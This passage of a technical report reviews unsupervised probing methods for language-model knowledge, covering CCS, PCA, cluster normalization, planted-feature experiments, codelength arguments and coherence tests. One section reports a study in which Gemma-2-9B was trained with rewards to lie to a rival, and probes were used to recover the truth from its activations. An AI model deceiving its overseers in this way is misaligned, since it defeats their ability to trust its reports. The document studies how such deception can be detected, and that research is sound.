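Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with only one of the two losses. They used the five datasets on which CCS had done well, and the scores for full CCS match those at the answer token. These are means and standard deviations over the seeds, in percent:

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 |
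| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |

Removing the consistency loss lowers average accuracy by less than two points, although the results vary more between seeds. Removing the confidence loss lowers it by 30 points. The larger drop is surprising because Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss only to stop the probe from giving every input a probability of 0.5.

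Schouten and Bloem checked whether hedging could explain the drop. They ruled out weights of zero by fixing the length of the weight vector, and they removed all directions along which the training activations do not vary. With both changes, probes trained only on the consistency loss still averaged 64%.

The confidence loss instead pulls the probe towards prominent features, because these give the largest weighted sums for weights of a given length. On IMDB, probes trained only on this loss had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the direction of greatest variation. Probes trained only on the consistency loss lay almost entirely outside the most variable directions. Directions with little variation give a low consistency loss because every probability along them is close to 0.5, so the two probabilities in a pair sum to nearly one whatever the texts mean.

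These results suggest that prominence matters more than consistency, but the experiment used the answer token, where consistency was least needed. PCA also does well there on all five datasets. It fails on three of them at the full stop, where a probe trained only on the confidence loss might also fail.

### Consistency relative to size

Schouten and Bloem conclude that a good probe should be consistent relative to how much its totals vary. Their method turns out to be closely related to a loss that Fry and colleagues had proposed two years earlier. Let a and b be the totals that a probe with weights of length 1 gives to the two halves of a pair. Fry and colleagues minimize the average of

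λ(a + b)² − (1 − λ)(a − b)²,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. The first term penalizes totals that do not cancel, and the second rewards totals that lie far apart. At λ = 0 only the second term remains, which gives PCA on the differences. At λ = 1 only the first remains, which is consistency alone. At λ = ½ the squares cancel and leave 2ab, which is also what Schouten and Bloem minimize.

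Here is how the three settings rate three directions, given their totals on a typical pair. The lowest value wins.

| Totals on the two halves | λ = 0 (PCA) | λ = ½ (relative consistency) | λ = 1 (consistency only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 and 0 | −9 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 and −0.1 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0 |

PCA selects the second direction because its totals are far apart, even though they do not cancel. Consistency alone does not distinguish the first direction from the third. Only the middle setting selects the first direction, which is both consistent and large enough to be meaningful.

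Schouten and Bloem reach this quantity by comparing two amounts of variation. Let X be the table of all centred activations, one per row, and C the table of sums, in which each row adds the two activations of one pair. Along a consistent direction the halves cancel, so C varies less than X. The directions with the largest drop are solutions n of

(CᵀC − XᵀX)n = μn.

This is an eigenproblem, a standard equation that a computer can solve directly without starting weights, so there are no seeds to vary. Solving it gives a ranked list of perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue μ that measures the drop.

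The top direction's accuracy, in the last column of the table of seeds, is within one point of the CCS median on the five stable datasets and between the lowest and highest CCS runs on the other four. The top direction also succeeds on the three datasets where PCA fails, so some form of consistency contributes there.

However, the method does not fully remove the preference for prominent features. Totals of 3 and −1.5 give 2ab = −9, which is lower and therefore better than the −2 for totals of 1 and −1, although only the second pair cancels perfectly. Schouten and Bloem also tried dividing by the total variation, which removes the effect of size, and the accuracy was mostly very similar.

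Fry and colleagues got the best results by using labels to choose λ. This raised average accuracy to 75.6%, compared with 71.1% for CCS, but the probe was no longer unsupervised. A different λ gave the directions closest to those of CCS, with an average similarity of 0.63, so balancing the two terms as CCS does is not the most accurate choice.

### When the top direction tracks sentiment

The eigenvalues can also show that a dataset contains several features that flip between the two halves of a pair. On Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue stands out clearly from the rest. On COPA, two stand out, and on SNLI the eigenvalues decline more gradually. Schouten and Bloem found flatter patterns like these on the datasets where CCS depended most on the seed.

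COPA asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event. CCS did badly on it, although some runs at the answer token reached 68%, so information about the right answer was available. To find out what the top direction represented, Schouten and Bloem looked at the questions on which it gave the two answers the most different totals. Unpleasant answers had high totals and pleasant ones had low totals:

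| Event | Unpleasant answer | Total | Pleasant answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host served dinner to his guests. | His guests went hungry. | 3.2 | His guests were gracious. | −2.3 |
| A man cut in front of me in the long line. | I confronted him. | 2.3 | I smiled at him. | −2.9 |

The pleasant answer is more likely in the first case, and the unpleasant answer is more likely in the second. A probe that reads this direction will therefore get one of the two cases wrong, whichever sign the researcher chooses. The probe is still coherent, because sentiment flips between the two answers in each case just as truth does.

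The second direction predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. Schouten and Bloem conclude that it probably encodes truth. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about sentiment, since a direction that encodes some other feature correlated with the right answer could also reach 70%. The sentiment interpretation is based on reading the most extreme examples, without a separate test on sentences labelled for sentiment. The eigenvalues showed that there were two candidate directions, but identifying what they encoded required a person to read examples for the first and labels for the second.

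## Experiments with planted features

A CCS probe can be coherent on new questions and still track the wrong feature. To find out how easily this happens, Farquhar and colleagues added a random yes-or-no property, unrelated to the right answer, to the prompt for each question. They then trained probes without labels and checked whether the probes tracked this property or the right answer.

### Two scores for every probe

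A random property agrees with the right answer on about half of the questions. The researcher knows both, and can score every probe against both:

| What the probe follows | Accuracy on the right answer | Accuracy on the planted feature |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 100% | 50% |
| The planted feature | 50% | 100% |
| Neither | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows why the second score is needed. If accuracy on the right answer falls to 50%, the added text may simply have confused the model.

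Farquhar and colleagues used Chinchilla, T5-11B and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B further trained to follow instructions. Their questions came from IMDb film reviews, BoolQ and DBpedia, a collection of short texts sorted by topic. For each prompt they trained CCS with fifty random seeds. They compared these probes with PCA, k-means (which sorts the differences between pair halves into two clusters), untrained probes and a probe trained on labels.

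### "Banana" and "Shed"

The standard IMDb prompts come in pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same review, but one ends with the sentiment label "positive" and the other with "negative". Farquhar and colleagues added a full stop and one more word to the end of each prompt. They used "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest, with the same word in both prompts of a pair.

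On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted sentiment well from the standard prompts. With the extra word, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and k-means predicted the word instead. The fifty CCS probes, which differed only in their starting weights, split into two groups, and many predicted the word with 100% accuracy.

The activations probably still held information about sentiment. The probe trained on labels did well, but Farquhar and colleagues scored it on its own training data, where a probe with thousands of weights can succeed by memorizing. Their plot of the activations is better evidence, because it shows the reviews separating mainly by the added word but also, less clearly, by sentiment.

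The outcome varied with the data and the model. On DBpedia, Chinchilla's activations varied most with the right answer and second most with the added word. PCA and k-means found the right answer, while CCS sometimes found it and sometimes found the added word. The added word affected T5-FLAN-XXL less than the other two models, though some of its CCS probes also followed the word. These results fit Farquhar and colleagues' explanation that the methods find the most prominent feature, which for Chinchilla on DBpedia happened to be the right answer.

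### Alice's stated opinion

The next experiment planted a more natural feature, since texts in real datasets do not end in "Banana". The prompt introduces Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with and copies. After the review, a sentence gives Alice's opinion, which is randomly "positive" or "negative". The text ends with the speaker's own verdict, which differs between the two halves of the pair.

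The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. On Chinchilla, the CCS probes no longer split into two groups. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed several repetitions, perhaps because of its instruction training.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that these probes may have nothing to do with Alice's beliefs. A probe could simply be detecting whether the two verdicts in the text are the same word. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the words match in the "positive" half of the pair and differ in the "negative" half. A probe that detects matching words therefore gives opposite outputs within each pair, has a low loss and predicts Alice's opinion perfectly. The prompt also says that everyone copies Alice, so a feature for how likely the second verdict is to follow the earlier text would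 give the same result.

Changing the wording could distinguish between some of these explanations. If Alice called a film "wonderful" or "dreadful", her opinion would still be clear, but a detector of matching words would fail. The main result holds under any of the explanations, because none of the three features is the sentiment of the review. But the result doesn't establish that CCS finds the beliefs of simulated characters.

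### How a probe can read a word that both halves share

In online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the "Banana" result should be impossible. Both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a confident "Banana" detector would give them the same probability and have a consistency loss of 1 on every pair. Its averaged prediction would always be 0.5, so it could not sort the reviews by word.

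One of the authors replied that the probes read a different feature, which combines the added word with the label before it:

| End of the text | "Banana" detector | Combined feature |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Shed | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 1 |

The combined feature is an exclusive or (XOR). It is 1 when either the label is "negative" or the added word is "Banana", but not both. The feature flips within each pair, so it can reach a low loss, and its value on the "positive" half shows which word was added. It is the probe from Farquhar and colleagues' first theorem, with the added word as the arbitrary feature. Centring removes the label but leaves the combined feature, because half of the "positive" texts have the value 1 and half have 0.

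A linear probe cannot compute the exclusive or of two features from those features alone, so it can read the exclusive or only if the activations already contain it. The reader doubted that a language model would compute anything so useless. The author suggested that a model might keep two features together with their exclusive or because later layers can then compute any yes-or-no function of the two with a weighted sum. He also reported seeing such combinations in plots that the paper does not include.

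The reader expected to refute the idea and tested it on LLaMA-2-13B with true and false statements about cities. Half the statements started with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". Linear probes recovered the exclusive or of the name and the negation almost perfectly. On a copy of the model with shuffled weights, they did no better than a probe that ignored the combination, so the feature seems to depend on what the model learned. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) bases its explanation of the planted-word results on the same idea.

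The combination can arise as a side effect if the label has a slightly larger effect before one word than before the other. Suppose that in one position of the activation, "positive" and "negative" produce 6 and −6 before "Banana", but 4 and −4 before "Shed". The average is 5 for the "positive" texts and −5 for the "negative" ones. Subtracting these averages leaves 1 and −1 for a "Banana" pair and −1 and 1 for a "Shed" pair. Centring left the same numbers for the mammal and reptile questions in the introduction, where they came from truth.

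The PCA results also suggest a combination of this kind. PCA received only the differences between the halves, which cancel anything that depends on the added word alone, so it could not have found the word unless the word changed the effect of the label.

The objection therefore fails, but the reply to it makes the problem harder to fix. The truth of a text such as "the sentiment is positive" is itself an exclusive or of the review's sentiment and the label. The author noted that it was unclear how more normalization could remove the unwanted combination without also removing the wanted one.

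### Cluster normalization

Laurito and colleagues found a way to do this in some cases. They average the two activations of each pair and group the pairs whose averages are similar. Within each group, they centre and rescale the "positive" and "negative" activations separately, then train CCS or PCA. Both halves of a pair contain the added word, so the average preserves its effect. The grouping should therefore put the "Banana" pairs in one cluster and the "Shed" pairs in another.

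In the previous example, suppose that a true text adds 0.5 in the "positive" half of each pair and a false one subtracts 0.5. The signs are reversed in the "negative" half.

| Review | Added word | Before centring | Centred over all pairs | Centred within clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Banana | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative | Banana | 5.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Positive | Shed | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
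| Negative | Shed | 3.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

After ordinary centring, the sign depends on the added word. After centring within clusters, it depends on the sentiment.

Laurito and colleagues tested the method on IMDb reviews with Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. They used pairs of random words instead of always "Banana" and "Shed", trained fifty probes per experiment and kept 30% of the data for testing. These are the mean accuracies with planted features:

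| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| PCA with cluster normalization | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Probe trained on labels | 0.94 | 0.85 |

Cluster normalization closes more than half of the gap to the labelled probe in three of the four comparisons with random words and opinions. In the fourth, PCA on Alice's opinion, it changes almost nothing. Laurito and colleagues centred the test data in the ordinary way, without clusters, so the gains must come from better probe directions. Results on five other models were mostly similar, but on Phi-2 the method made CCS worse in the opinion experiment.

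Laurito and colleagues report that on Mistral-7B most of the ordinary CCS probes were near chance on the sentiment, and only a few predicted Alice's opinion. The 0.56 for ordinary CCS is therefore not evidence that the probes generally learned her opinion. This result matches the third row of the table of possible outcomes, in which the planted text disrupts the probe but does not become what the probe predicts.

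The method assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the right answer. Laurito and colleagues list this as a limitation but think the assumption holds in practice. Averaging cancels a feature that flips with the label, such as whether the text is true. But both halves quote the same review, so a model may represent the review as positive in both. That information would remain in the average, and the clusters could then form around sentiment.

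If the clusters in the example followed sentiment, normalization would remove truth and leave only the planted word. The "positive" texts average 5.5 for positive reviews and 4.5 for negative ones, and subtracting these averages leaves 1 for every "Banana" text and −1 for every "Shed" text. The right answers therefore have to be mixed within every cluster, not only across the dataset. Laurito and colleagues found that cluster normalization tended to help on unmodified reviews too, so their clusters probably did not follow sentiment closely.

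A rival feature that usually agrees with the truth is also harder to remove than a random one. Suppose the clusters separate questions by what a typical person would answer, and that answer is right nine times out of ten. Among the questions where that person would say "Yes", a truth feature with values of 1 and −1 averages 0.8 on the "Yes" texts, so centring shrinks it from 1 to 0.2 on the nine questions in ten where the person is right. The method works best on features like "Banana", which have nothing to do with the answer.

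### Alice's implied opinion

In another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, Alice never states an opinion on the question being asked. Each DBpedia prompt gives three worked examples in which Alice picks a topic, then a new text with two possible topics. Alice is always right in the standard version, but in the modified version she picks the wrong topic whenever the text is about a company, and the prompt includes an explanation that she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts are about companies.

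The probe's sign needs care because Alice is right about everything except companies, so a probe that follows her is right on one half of the data and wrong on the other. Farquhar and colleagues chose the sign using only the other topics, then tested the probes on companies. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing relatively well on everything else. PCA and k-means kept high accuracy on both. In this experiment, the consistency loss did not make CCS more resistant to Alice's opinion than the simpler methods.

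Whether those CCS probes made a mistake is debatable. The final line of each prompt reports which choice Alice makes, and its two versions differ only in that choice. Read literally, the version with the choice Alice would make is true, so a probe that detects whether the sentence is true should follow her choice. Farquhar and colleagues count this as an error because they want the probes to identify the topic of the text. The experiment shows that the probes do not reliably find the topic, but it is weaker evidence that they track a character's opinion rather than the truth.

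Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on Mistral-7B or two other models. None of their CCS probes came close to Alice's answers on companies, and most found the right topic. But Mistral-7B's own zero-shot accuracy on companies fell from 96% to 39%. CCS therefore recovered the topic where the model's output mostly did not, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. Laurito and colleagues suspect that model size explains the difference, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral-7B and may represent Alice's attitude more prominently.

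### Changing the instructions

Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts with no planted feature, giving Chinchilla questions from TruthfulQA, each with a proposed answer, and asking whether the answer was true. One variant added instructions to take questions literally and avoid common myths. A second presented them as instructions given to a Professor Smith. Both variants raised the accuracy of the unsupervised methods, especially PCA and k-means. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that detected the model's knowledge would not depend on such details of the prompt.

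This argument needs another measurement. The instructions might have changed how well the model evaluates the answers, in which case even a perfect truth probe would improve. Laurito and colleagues' version of the experiment helps to rule this out. They used CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements, because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. These are the accuracies on Mistral-7B:

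| Method | Default | Literal instructions | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on labels | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| PCA | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CCS | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The labelled probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the information was about as easy to extract with labels each time. Only the unsupervised methods improved. The most likely explanation is that the instructions made truth more prominent relative to the other features. Cluster normalization changed these figures by at most one point, which makes sense if no feature shared by both halves was causing the problem.

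Laurito and colleagues instead interpret the effect as a sign that the prompt changes whose knowledge the model simulates. The labelled probe's constant accuracy doesn't rule this out, because different simulated speakers could agree on most of the statements. On other models, Farquhar and colleagues found less systematic differences between the prompts.

### Which feature wins

Canavan and colleagues compared several planted features on the same task. They used Llama 3.1 8B and mathematics problems from GSM8K, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. They then picked one of the two solutions at random and marked it in one of three ways:

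| Planted feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A character in the prompt agrees with the solution | A loss of more than 10 points |
| The solution has extra punctuation | Within 5 points |
| The solution is in the past or future tense | Within 2 points |

The figures apply to most of the study's methods, which included CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting the model. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's agreement did the most damage because it is the most prominent of the three features to the model.

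That explanation risks being circular, since the only evidence that agreement is more prominent is that the probes followed it more. Researchers could avoid this by first measuring how much of the variation among the activations each feature accounts for, then predicting which one CCS will find. The same prediction for PCA would be true by definition, because PCA finds the direction of greatest variation. The plots of Chinchilla's activations come closest to such a test of CCS. On IMDb the added word dominated and many CCS probes followed it, while on DBpedia the right answer dominated and CCS found it more often.

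A probe can also pick up a feature that nobody planted instead of the intended one. The LIAR dataset contains public statements with one label for factual correctness and another for political stance, and the two are uncorrelated. Canavan and colleagues asked about factual correctness in the prompt, but every method except those that combined many PCA directions agreed more with the political stance labels. One of these methods was a probe trained on labeled examples of simple number comparisons, so labels from an easier task did not ensure that the probe detected truth on a harder one. Canavan and colleagues also tried cluster normalization on part of their data and do not think the results change their conclusions.

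### Planted features compared with control tasks

Planted features have the structure and the randomness that Hewitt and Liang wanted in a control task. They have structure because the added word or sentence determines the feature's value, so a probe can apply what it learned to new examples. They are random in that no probe can predict the planted feature from the right answer, or the right answer from the planted feature.

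The two designs intervene at different points:

| | Control task | Planted feature |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher changes | The labels | The network's input |
| What training rewards | Predicting the random labels | Any confident and consistent answers |
| What a high score on the random property shows | The probe can learn arbitrary labels | The probe prefers this feature to the right answer |

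A control task tests a probe's capacity by making it learn something arbitrary. A planted-feature experiment shows which of two properties the probe follows when it could follow either. Even a very small probe can follow the planted one, because reading a single prominent direction takes almost no capacity. So shrinking the probe, which raised selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, would not have stopped it from following "Banana".

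If a probe follows the planted feature, its training method does not favour truth over everything else, but if it follows the right answer, the experiment shows only that the method favoured truth over that one feature in that set of prompts. For example, extra punctuation did little harm to most methods on GSM8K, but the same methods still picked up political stance instead of truth on LIAR.

Unlike a control task, an added word or opinion changes the model's activations and may make the model worse at the real task. Researchers therefore need a labelled probe with held-out test data alongside the unsupervised ones. On Mistral-7B, Laurito and colleagues' labelled probe still scored 0.94 with the random words added, which shows that the activations still held information about sentiment.

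### Why the two features have to disagree

A test of this kind works only because the planted feature and the right answer differ on many questions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows that a probe can be badly misleading when the two never differ in its training data. In the paper's game, a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and has to report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these cases could be reading either.

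The study used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival in every test case. When the model was speaking to a rival, a probe trained on truthful answers to allies ranked a random case with bit 1 above a random case with bit 0 only 0.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 100% on the same activations, so they still contained the bit's true value. The second probe had about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the two labels.

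Two probes trained on Llama-3.1-8B with the same amount of data but different system prompts both classified held-out ally cases perfectly. On the same rival cases, one scored 8.0% and the other 98.6%, a difference that a researcher could not have predicted from the ally data.

Labels fixed the sign of these probes. CCS leaves the sign ambiguous, so testing it only on rival cases would be useless, because the prescribed answer there is always the opposite of the truth. The test must include questions on which the features agree and questions on which they disagree, and an even split separates the features best. Random planting produces such a split. The implied-opinion experiment also produced one, because Alice was wrong about companies and right about everything else.

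Researchers can assign Alice's opinion at random, but they can't assign what most people believe, and a probe that detects popular belief instead of truth is a more worrying possibility. To separate popular belief from truth, they need questions that most people get wrong but someone can answer correctly, such as questions about common misconceptions.

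## Description length and held-out coherence without labels

Codelength and mutual information both depend on supplied labels. Burns and colleagues designed CCS for questions without such labels, so applying either measure to a CCS probe requires a substitute, and the obvious one is the probe's own answers. The arguments below about codelength, mutual information and counting bits are original to this report unless the text names a source.

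### Coding the probe's own answers

Suppose a CCS probe has sorted 1,000 questions into a "Yes" group and a "No" group. In Voita and Titov's setup, Alice would send these answers to Bob, who already has the activations, and a short code would count in the probe's favour. But CCS training uses only the activations. If Alice and Bob have agreed on the training procedure and the random starting weights, Bob can train the same probe himself and read off all 1,000 answers, so Alice sends no bits, whatever feature the probe follows.

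Alice could instead use the online code, training a fresh linear probe on growing portions of the answers. The total code length would then be above zero. But because the answers come from a linear rule, the fresh probe can learn that rule from the differences between paired activations, whatever feature it tracks. The number of examples needed depends mainly on how prominent the feature is. The planted word dominated Chinchilla's activations on film reviews, so the answers of a probe that followed "Banana" would probably have a shorter code than those of a probe that followed sentiment.

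A probe that gives every question the same answer has the shortest code. Suppose Alice and Bob ignore the activations and predict each answer from the earlier ones. If the first k answers were all "Yes", they give another "Yes" probability (k + 1)/(k + 2). A thousand identical answers then take log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. A linear CCS probe cannot answer all its training questions the same way, because centring prevents it, but lopsided answers also have short codes. If 990 of the 1,000 answers fall in one group, the same method needs fewer than 90 bits, compared with about 1,000 for an even split with no pattern.

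A simple fix for this fault is to count only the bits that the activations save compared with a code that ignores them. A constant labelling then saves no bits, but the bias toward prominent features remains.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues apply a related idea more successfully in *Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their method searches for logically consistent labels that a language model can predict from one another. Predictability alone would favour giving every example the same label, but consistency rules out, for instance, calling two conflicting answers both correct. The labels it finds are about as useful for training as human ones on common misconceptions, mathematics and judging how helpful a reply is. Predictable labels can therefore be accurate, at least where the model readily represents the right concept. But predictability does not prove accuracy, because labels that recorded what most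 people believe could be just as consistent and easy to predict.

### Mutual information gives every feature the same score

In the experiments with planted features, the wording of a prompt determines which random word it contains and what opinion the film expert states. For a question with a definite answer, it also determines the right answer. If the activations preserve the prompt, an observer with unlimited computing power can recover all three, and no uncertainty remains:

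I(feature; activations) = H(feature) − 0 = H(feature).

Each feature splits the questions evenly, so each scores exactly one bit per question.

Usable information counts only what a limited probe can extract, so it separates features that are easy to read from hard ones. This distinction rarely helps here, because a rival feature can mislead a linear CCS probe only if a linear probe can read it. Laurito and colleagues' labelled probe, for example, could still read sentiment after they added random words. Estimating the usable information about the right answer also requires labels.

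### Why the CCS loss is not a codelength

The CCS loss needs no labels, but it cannot serve as a codelength. A codelength is −log₂ of the probability that a code gives to a message, and the CCS loss contains no message. It is a sum of squared terms computed from the probe's outputs, which Bob can compute for himself. The two also penalize mistakes differently, since a probe that gives probability 1 to both halves of a pair has a CCS loss of 2, whereas a code that gives probability 0 to the true label needs infinitely many bits.

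In *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) propose a version that comes closer. They measure incoherence as the distance from a set of probabilities to the nearest coherent set. If the distance for each probability is 2(p − q)², where p is the coherent value and q is the probe's output, the sum over the set equals the CCS consistency loss. For the incoherent output in the introduction, 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.8 for "No", the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45, and the loss is 0.49. The 0.55 is also the averaged prediction that CCS uses to answer the question.

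Hess and Levine also consider using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance. The nearest coherent pair is then 0.6 and 0.4, and the incoherence is exactly one bit. If the two texts had probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 of being true, a code based on the probe's outputs would use one bit more on average than the best code to tell Bob whether each text is true.

However, the 0.6 comes from the probe's own outputs. By this measure, a probe wastes no bits whether it gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" or the reverse. Hess and Levine suggest replacing the confidence loss as well, for example with the entropy of the nearest coherent probabilities, which is 0.97 bits for 0.6 and 0.4. Both parts of the loss would then be in bits, but a probe could bring both to zero by using any feature to give one answer a probability of 1 and the other 0.

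### Ranking rival readings with a few labels

Codelength becomes useful again once the researcher has a small set of trusted labels. Suppose a CCS direction might represent either the right answer or the popular answer. The researcher collects 100 questions and labels each one both ways, choosing them so that the two labels differ on 20. The direction's predictions match the right answer on 17 of these 20 and the popular answer on 3. On the other 80 questions, where the labels agree, its predictions differ from them 5 times.

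Alice now sends each set of labels with a code that gives probability 0.9 to the direction's answer. A label that matches that answer takes 0.15 bits to send, and one that doesn't takes 3.32 bits.

| Reading of the direction | Matches | Mismatches | Codelength in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 92 | 8 | 41 |
| Popular answer | 78 | 22 | 85 |

The whole 44-bit gap comes from the 20 disputed questions. The two readings take the same number of bits on the other 80, so adding more questions of that kind would not widen the gap.

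When answers are yes-or-no and the code is fixed, codelength ranks the readings in the same order as accuracy. It adds information only when the direction gives graded probabilities. The comparison also requires labels from people, and a ranking on questions people can answer is weak evidence about questions nobody can answer, where the direction might follow something else.

### How many bits it takes to choose a probe

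Labels may be practical if the researcher needs only a few. Determining the sign of one probe takes one bit, and choosing among K equally plausible probes takes log₂ K bits, which is 10 bits for 1,024 probes.

Burns usually imagined that one to three bits would remain, and thought that even ten would make little difference. He hoped that a future language model would represent only a few features that behave like truth, such as what is true and what a human would say, and that researchers could list them all. Roger, who found twenty perpendicular probes with similar accuracy, estimated at least twenty bits. Choosing one of twenty probes takes only 4.3 bits, but Roger pointed out that combinations of the probes often work well too. If each probe can be either included or left out, there are 2²⁰ possible combinations.

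Roger's figure counts directions, but a researcher who wants answers needs to choose only among directions that give different answers. If all 2²⁰ combinations gave the same answers, the choice would take no bits. If they fell into four groups with identical answers within each group, it would take two. A researcher who accepts some errors also needs fewer bits when the combinations partly agree. Suppose they agree on 980 of 1,000 questions and give every possible set of answers to the other 20. Picking the best combination takes 20 bits, but any combination differs from the best on at most 20 answers.

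Even twenty bits takes only twenty correct labels if each question splits the remaining candidates in half. Random questions are less efficient. The first two of Roger's probes on UnifiedQA disagree on at most 17% of the questions, so a researcher labeling random questions would need about six labels on average to tell them apart.

I think the source of the bits matters more than their number. If the candidates disagree mostly on questions that people cannot answer, people may be unable to supply even one bit. Burns suggested a way to get one without labels. On a question too hard for any human, a feature for what a human would say should be near 0.5, while a feature for what the model has computed should be near 0 or 1.

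The suggestion depends on graded outputs, which CCS training distorts. The confidence loss penalizes an output of 0.5, so training on such questions pushes the probe away from the intermediate outputs that the researcher wants to detect. People also give confident wrong answers, and a feature that represented those would not produce intermediate outputs either.

### From yes-or-no answers to credences

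Accuracy and selectivity cannot detect this distortion, because they depend only on how a probe classifies the answers. A probe that outputs 0.51 and 0.49 for a pair classifies it the same way as one that outputs 0.99 and 0.01. Reading these outputs as credences therefore requires separate evidence.

It is unclear what a language model's credence would be. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that credences attach to whole propositions, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to tokens. The probability of the token "yes" is an imperfect substitute, since other words can also express assent. A probe gives one number for a whole statement, but calling that number the model's credence still requires an argument.

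One requirement is calibration, which means that about 80% of the statements to which a probe gives about 0.8 are true. Checking this requires labels, and Burns and colleagues left the calibration of CCS probabilities to future work. Coherence does not guarantee calibration. A probe that always gives 0.9 to one answer and 0.1 to the other is perfectly coherent, but if it favours the right answer only 60% of the time, it is badly overconfident.

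### Testing rules that the probe did not learn

Coherence itself can be a real test if the researcher checks rules that played no part in training. CCS trains on negation, so a low loss on new pairs shows only that the probe extends the same rule to new questions. Compound statements bring in other rules of probability:

- P(A and B) ≤ P(A), and P(A and B) ≤ P(B)
- P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
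- P(A and not A) = 0

If a probe gives 0.9 to "Cats are mammals" and 0.7 to "Paris is larger than Rome", it should give the two joined by "and" something between 0.6 and 0.7. None of this takes labels. The rules are most useful together, because some poor probes satisfy several of them:

| What the probe does | "And" no more likely than either part | "And" likely enough | Contradictions near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
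| Gives 0 to every text containing "and", otherwise reads truth | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives 0.5 to everything | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reads whether the text is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reads whether the text is true in some consistent story | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Centring can produce false violations. Suppose half of the simple statements are true, and the probe gives true ones a total of 2.2 (a probability of 0.9) and false ones a total of −2.2 (a probability of 0.1). If the statements are unrelated, only a quarter of the compounds made by joining two with "and" are true, so the compounds' totals average −1.1. Centring the compounds as a separate group adds 1.1 to each total. A false compound then gets a probability of 0.25, which is higher than the 0.1 of its false part, even though the direction separates true from false perfectly. Centring the compounds with the averages from the simple statements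 avoids this problem, but it doesn't remove any effect the word "and" has on the activations.

A violation may come from the language model rather than the probe, since the model may be unable to evaluate compound statements. Hess and Levine suggest training on the additional rules, with several probes and several wordings of each statement. That might find a better direction, but any rule used in training can no longer serve as a held-out test.

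### Coherence in probes trained with labels

Even probes trained with labels can fail on negation. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann trained MLP probes on LLaMA-30B's activations for true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes were 81–83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject left out of the training data, but only 37–41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

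A coherent probe classifies exactly one of a statement and its negation as true, so it is right about both or wrong about both, and its accuracy on the two sets should be equal. If the facts chosen for negation were about as hard as the rest, the gap between these figures means that the probes classified both versions the same way at least four times in ten. Adding the scientific facts themselves and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

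Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured coherence directly in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, using probes trained with labels on 12 language models. Their probes sort statements into true, false and neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. They trained more probes on sentences of the form "Given x, P" to estimate how likely P is if x holds. They then checked whether the outputs for P, x and "Given x, P" could all come from one probability distribution.

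In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs met this standard exactly, but the violations were mostly small. Across models, the median adjustment needed for coherence was 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for word definitions.

Dies and colleagues used only statements x that the probe did not classify as false, so the probability of x being false was usually low. When that probability is zero, their rules require the outputs for "Given x, P" to equal those for P exactly, which helps explain why perfect coherence was so rare. The small adjustments therefore show mainly that adding "Given x" changes the output for P very little. A probe that ignored the added clause and read some other feature of P would do equally well, and one that always assigned a probability of one third to each of the three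 classes would be perfectly coherent.

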